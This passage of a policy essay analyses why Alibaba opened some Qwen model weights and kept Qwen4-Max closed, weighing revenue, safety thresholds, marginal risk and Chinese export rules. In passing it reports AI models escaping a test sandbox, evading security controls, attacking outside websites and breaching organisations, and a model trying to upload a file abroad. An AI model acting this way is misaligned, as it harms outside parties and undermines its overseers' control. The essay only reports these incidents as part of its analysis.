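Revenue still shaped the August release. On 3 August Alibaba (2026) announced that Qwen3.8-Max was available through its API and that the weights would follow the next week, giving the paid service a nine-day head start. In the same announcement, it reported that the model ranked fifth in Text Arena and second in Vision Arena, which compares how well models handle images. The published weights lack that ability. The licence's limit on large resellers also fits the revenue explanation.

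Falling prices complicate the revenue explanation a little. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* gives the closed May model's price as $7.50 per million output tokens. Lv reports about $6 for Qwen3.8-Max, and Qwen4-Max costs $4.50. The price presumably fell because the new model is cheaper to run, but it should have risen if Alibaba had closed Qwen4-Max to charge more per token.

The explanation is more plausible if Alibaba wanted to be the only seller rather than to charge a high price. Lv points out that good open models make it hard for anyone to keep API prices high, which would help explain why the price of a closed model kept falling.

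### More safeguards, but closed weights

Qwen4-Max is the hardest case for every explanation that involves safety. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max with no safety results. Three months later it launched Qwen4-Max, which has the same total size and far more safeguards, but kept the weights private.

UDN's *阿里巴巴發布新一代AI模型Qwen4-Max 成本降58%並強化安全防護*, a Taiwanese news report, quotes Alibaba's WeChat account as saying that the company's security experts had not found the model capable of causing large-scale cybersecurity risks. According to Clubic, they also believed that it couldn't help a malicious user with chemical or biological weapons. If Alibaba publishes models that fall below a danger threshold, it would seem to have had good grounds for publishing Qwen4-Max.

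If Alibaba found no serious danger but tested the model only with its refusals active, safety was still a good reason to host the model instead of publishing its weights. If it removed the refusals first and got the same result, that result supports publishing the weights, and Alibaba must have had another reason for keeping them private.

Alibaba could settle much of this by describing its tests, but TecAdmin found neither a technical report nor a model card at launch.

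The safety claims may also have had a commercial purpose. Clubic says that Alibaba needed to repair its image after Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to Beijing. It adds that France's finance ministry had stopped a trial of Qwen because the answers were too slanted on China. Companies buying a model to write software also care whether its code is secure. Clubic quotes figures showing that Qwen4-Max wrote functions that both worked and were secure 31.8 percent of the time, up from 22.0 percent, without being prompted to consider security. The model still failed more than two thirds of the time, and writing more secure code doesn't show that it is safe to publish.

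A company can add safeguards to make its model safer and keep the model closed so that it is the only one selling it.

### Marginal risk

Defenders of the safety explanation could reply that Alibaba's threshold depends on what other companies have already published, in which case it would apply to a model's marginal risk.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for assessing how much risk open models add. The assessor picks a particular threat, such as a cyberattack, and works out how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The assessor then examines the evidence that open weights make the threat worse, considers how hard the extra harm would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers applied the method to existing studies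 and found too little evidence to tell how much risk open models added.

The argument is fairly good for Qwen3.8-Max, because the slightly stronger Kimi K3 was already public. An attacker with enough hardware to run Alibaba's model could probably run Moonshot's too. Ding and Anderson report that K3 broke out of a testing environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and that researchers said the test showed it lacked cybersecurity controls. Attackers were also already using open models. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

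Alibaba promised its weights before K3's were available, but Moonshot had already published the weights of K2 and K2.5, so Alibaba could reasonably expect Moonshot to publish K3's too. The argument is still weaker for Qwen3.8-27B, because people with a single graphics card could not run K3.

#### When each release moves the baseline

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose each developer publishes a model only if it is at most five points stronger than the best open model. After ten such releases, the best open model could be 50 points stronger than at the start, and nobody would have judged whether the whole increase was safe.

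This process can happen even when developers aren't careful. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, it compared the model with other open models, including Qwen3. Alibaba had published no dangerous-capability tests for Qwen3, but Qwen3's release helped set the baseline that made gpt-oss look like a small addition.

Under a relative test alone, every company can match the least cautious one, and a company that expects a rival to publish something similar next week has no reason to wait. A developer can limit this problem by also using an absolute threshold. OpenAI checked both whether gpt-oss reached its High capability level and whether it added much beyond other open models.

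#### Closed models that rivals had overtaken

If Alibaba had followed a relative threshold, it would have opened its closed models once open models caught up. R1 was already available when Alibaba promised to publish Qwen2.5-Max, but Alibaba never published it. Kimi K2.5 overtook Qwen3-Max-Thinking in January 2026, and Alibaba kept that model closed too. By mid-August, Kimi K3 and two of Alibaba's own open models had passed Qwen3.7-Max on the index. Publishing its weights would have added little general capability to what was available, but Alibaba kept them private.

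This is weaker evidence for the older models, because Alibaba may have seen no point in preparing weights that few people would want. But it does mean the danger of adding capability can't explain why those models are still closed. The relative threshold helps explain one decision, the release of Qwen3.8-Max, but Alibaba has never said it made the comparison.

### A threshold set after the summer

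Alibaba could also have adopted a threshold for the first time in the autumn of 2026, when it had reasons to reconsider. Ding and Anderson describe how models from Anthropic and OpenAI evaded security controls over the summer and attacked outside websites. Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their models' offensive abilities, and in early November China's top economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

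The scores allow for this, since Qwen4-Max is probably well ahead of every Qwen model with public weights.

The timing is less helpful. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations by its models. Alibaba published the Max weights on 12 August and Flash-Next two weeks after that. Two weeks is a short time for a large company to change its policy, so the change could have come later. But the filter for Qwen4-Max's data must have taken planning. If Alibaba applied it to the pretraining data, it was probably already worried about offensive hacking around the time it published Qwen3.8-Max.

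It would also be odd for Alibaba to adopt a threshold and not mention it. The company used the Qwen4-Max launch to advertise its data filter, extra safety training and expert review. A rule against publishing weights above a certain level would have fitted easily into that announcement and improved Alibaba's reputation. In the press release, as quoted by TecAdmin, Alibaba promised that "open-weight, smaller-scale models" would come soon, describing them only by size.

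### The export rules

China's government may also have influenced the November decision. The Ministry of Commerce's October draft would ban exports of attack tools and require a licence to export the weights and unpublished core technology of certain large models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would qualify if it had 2 trillion or more parameters, used at least 10^26 calculations in training, or ranked in the world's top ten on one of many measures. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds the condition that the developer trained the model on "important data", meaning information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety.

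Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and ranked sixth on Code Arena, a coding leaderboard, so it appears to meet both the size and the ranking criteria. It may not meet the third criterion, on computation, because the largest Chinese models for which ChinaTalk gives estimates took about a fifth of the required amount. Qwen3.8-Max is also above the size limit, but the draft exempts technology that is already public. The small Qwen4 model that Alibaba published in December is far below the limit.

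The draft therefore matches the line between open and closed Qwen4 models well, but it wouldn't have banned Alibaba from publishing the Max weights. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry said that open-source development would get automatic licences, so exports could go ahead once a company had registered them.

Closing the model was still simpler. A temporary requirement to register exports took effect on 16 October, a month before the launch. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover publishing weights. The ministry said that the controls wouldn't apply to foreign customers who use a model through apps, websites or online services. Alibaba lists prices for Qwen4-Max in Singapore and Virginia. Running the model on servers abroad would count as an export,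 but the ministry said that the export could qualify for automatic licensing if the Chinese provider owned the servers.

The government was considering limits before the draft. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* reported that Alibaba had attended meetings where ministry officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max the following month. ChinaTalk points out that exempting public technology gives companies a reason to release large models before the rule takes effect. Alibaba could have had the same reason in August, but officials hadn't settled on any restrictions by then, and no report says that this led Alibaba to hurry.

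If the draft did influence the Qwen4-Max decision, the government set the threshold, not Alibaba. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, so safety would be part of the reason. But Charles Li, an analyst at TeamT5, a company that tracks hacking in the Asia-Pacific region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing also sees advanced cyber capabilities as strategic assets. The limit of 2 trillion parameters also restricts models by size, whatever tests show about the harm they could do. And the draft can't explain why Alibaba kept its Max models closed from January 2025 to May 2026, before the reported talks began.
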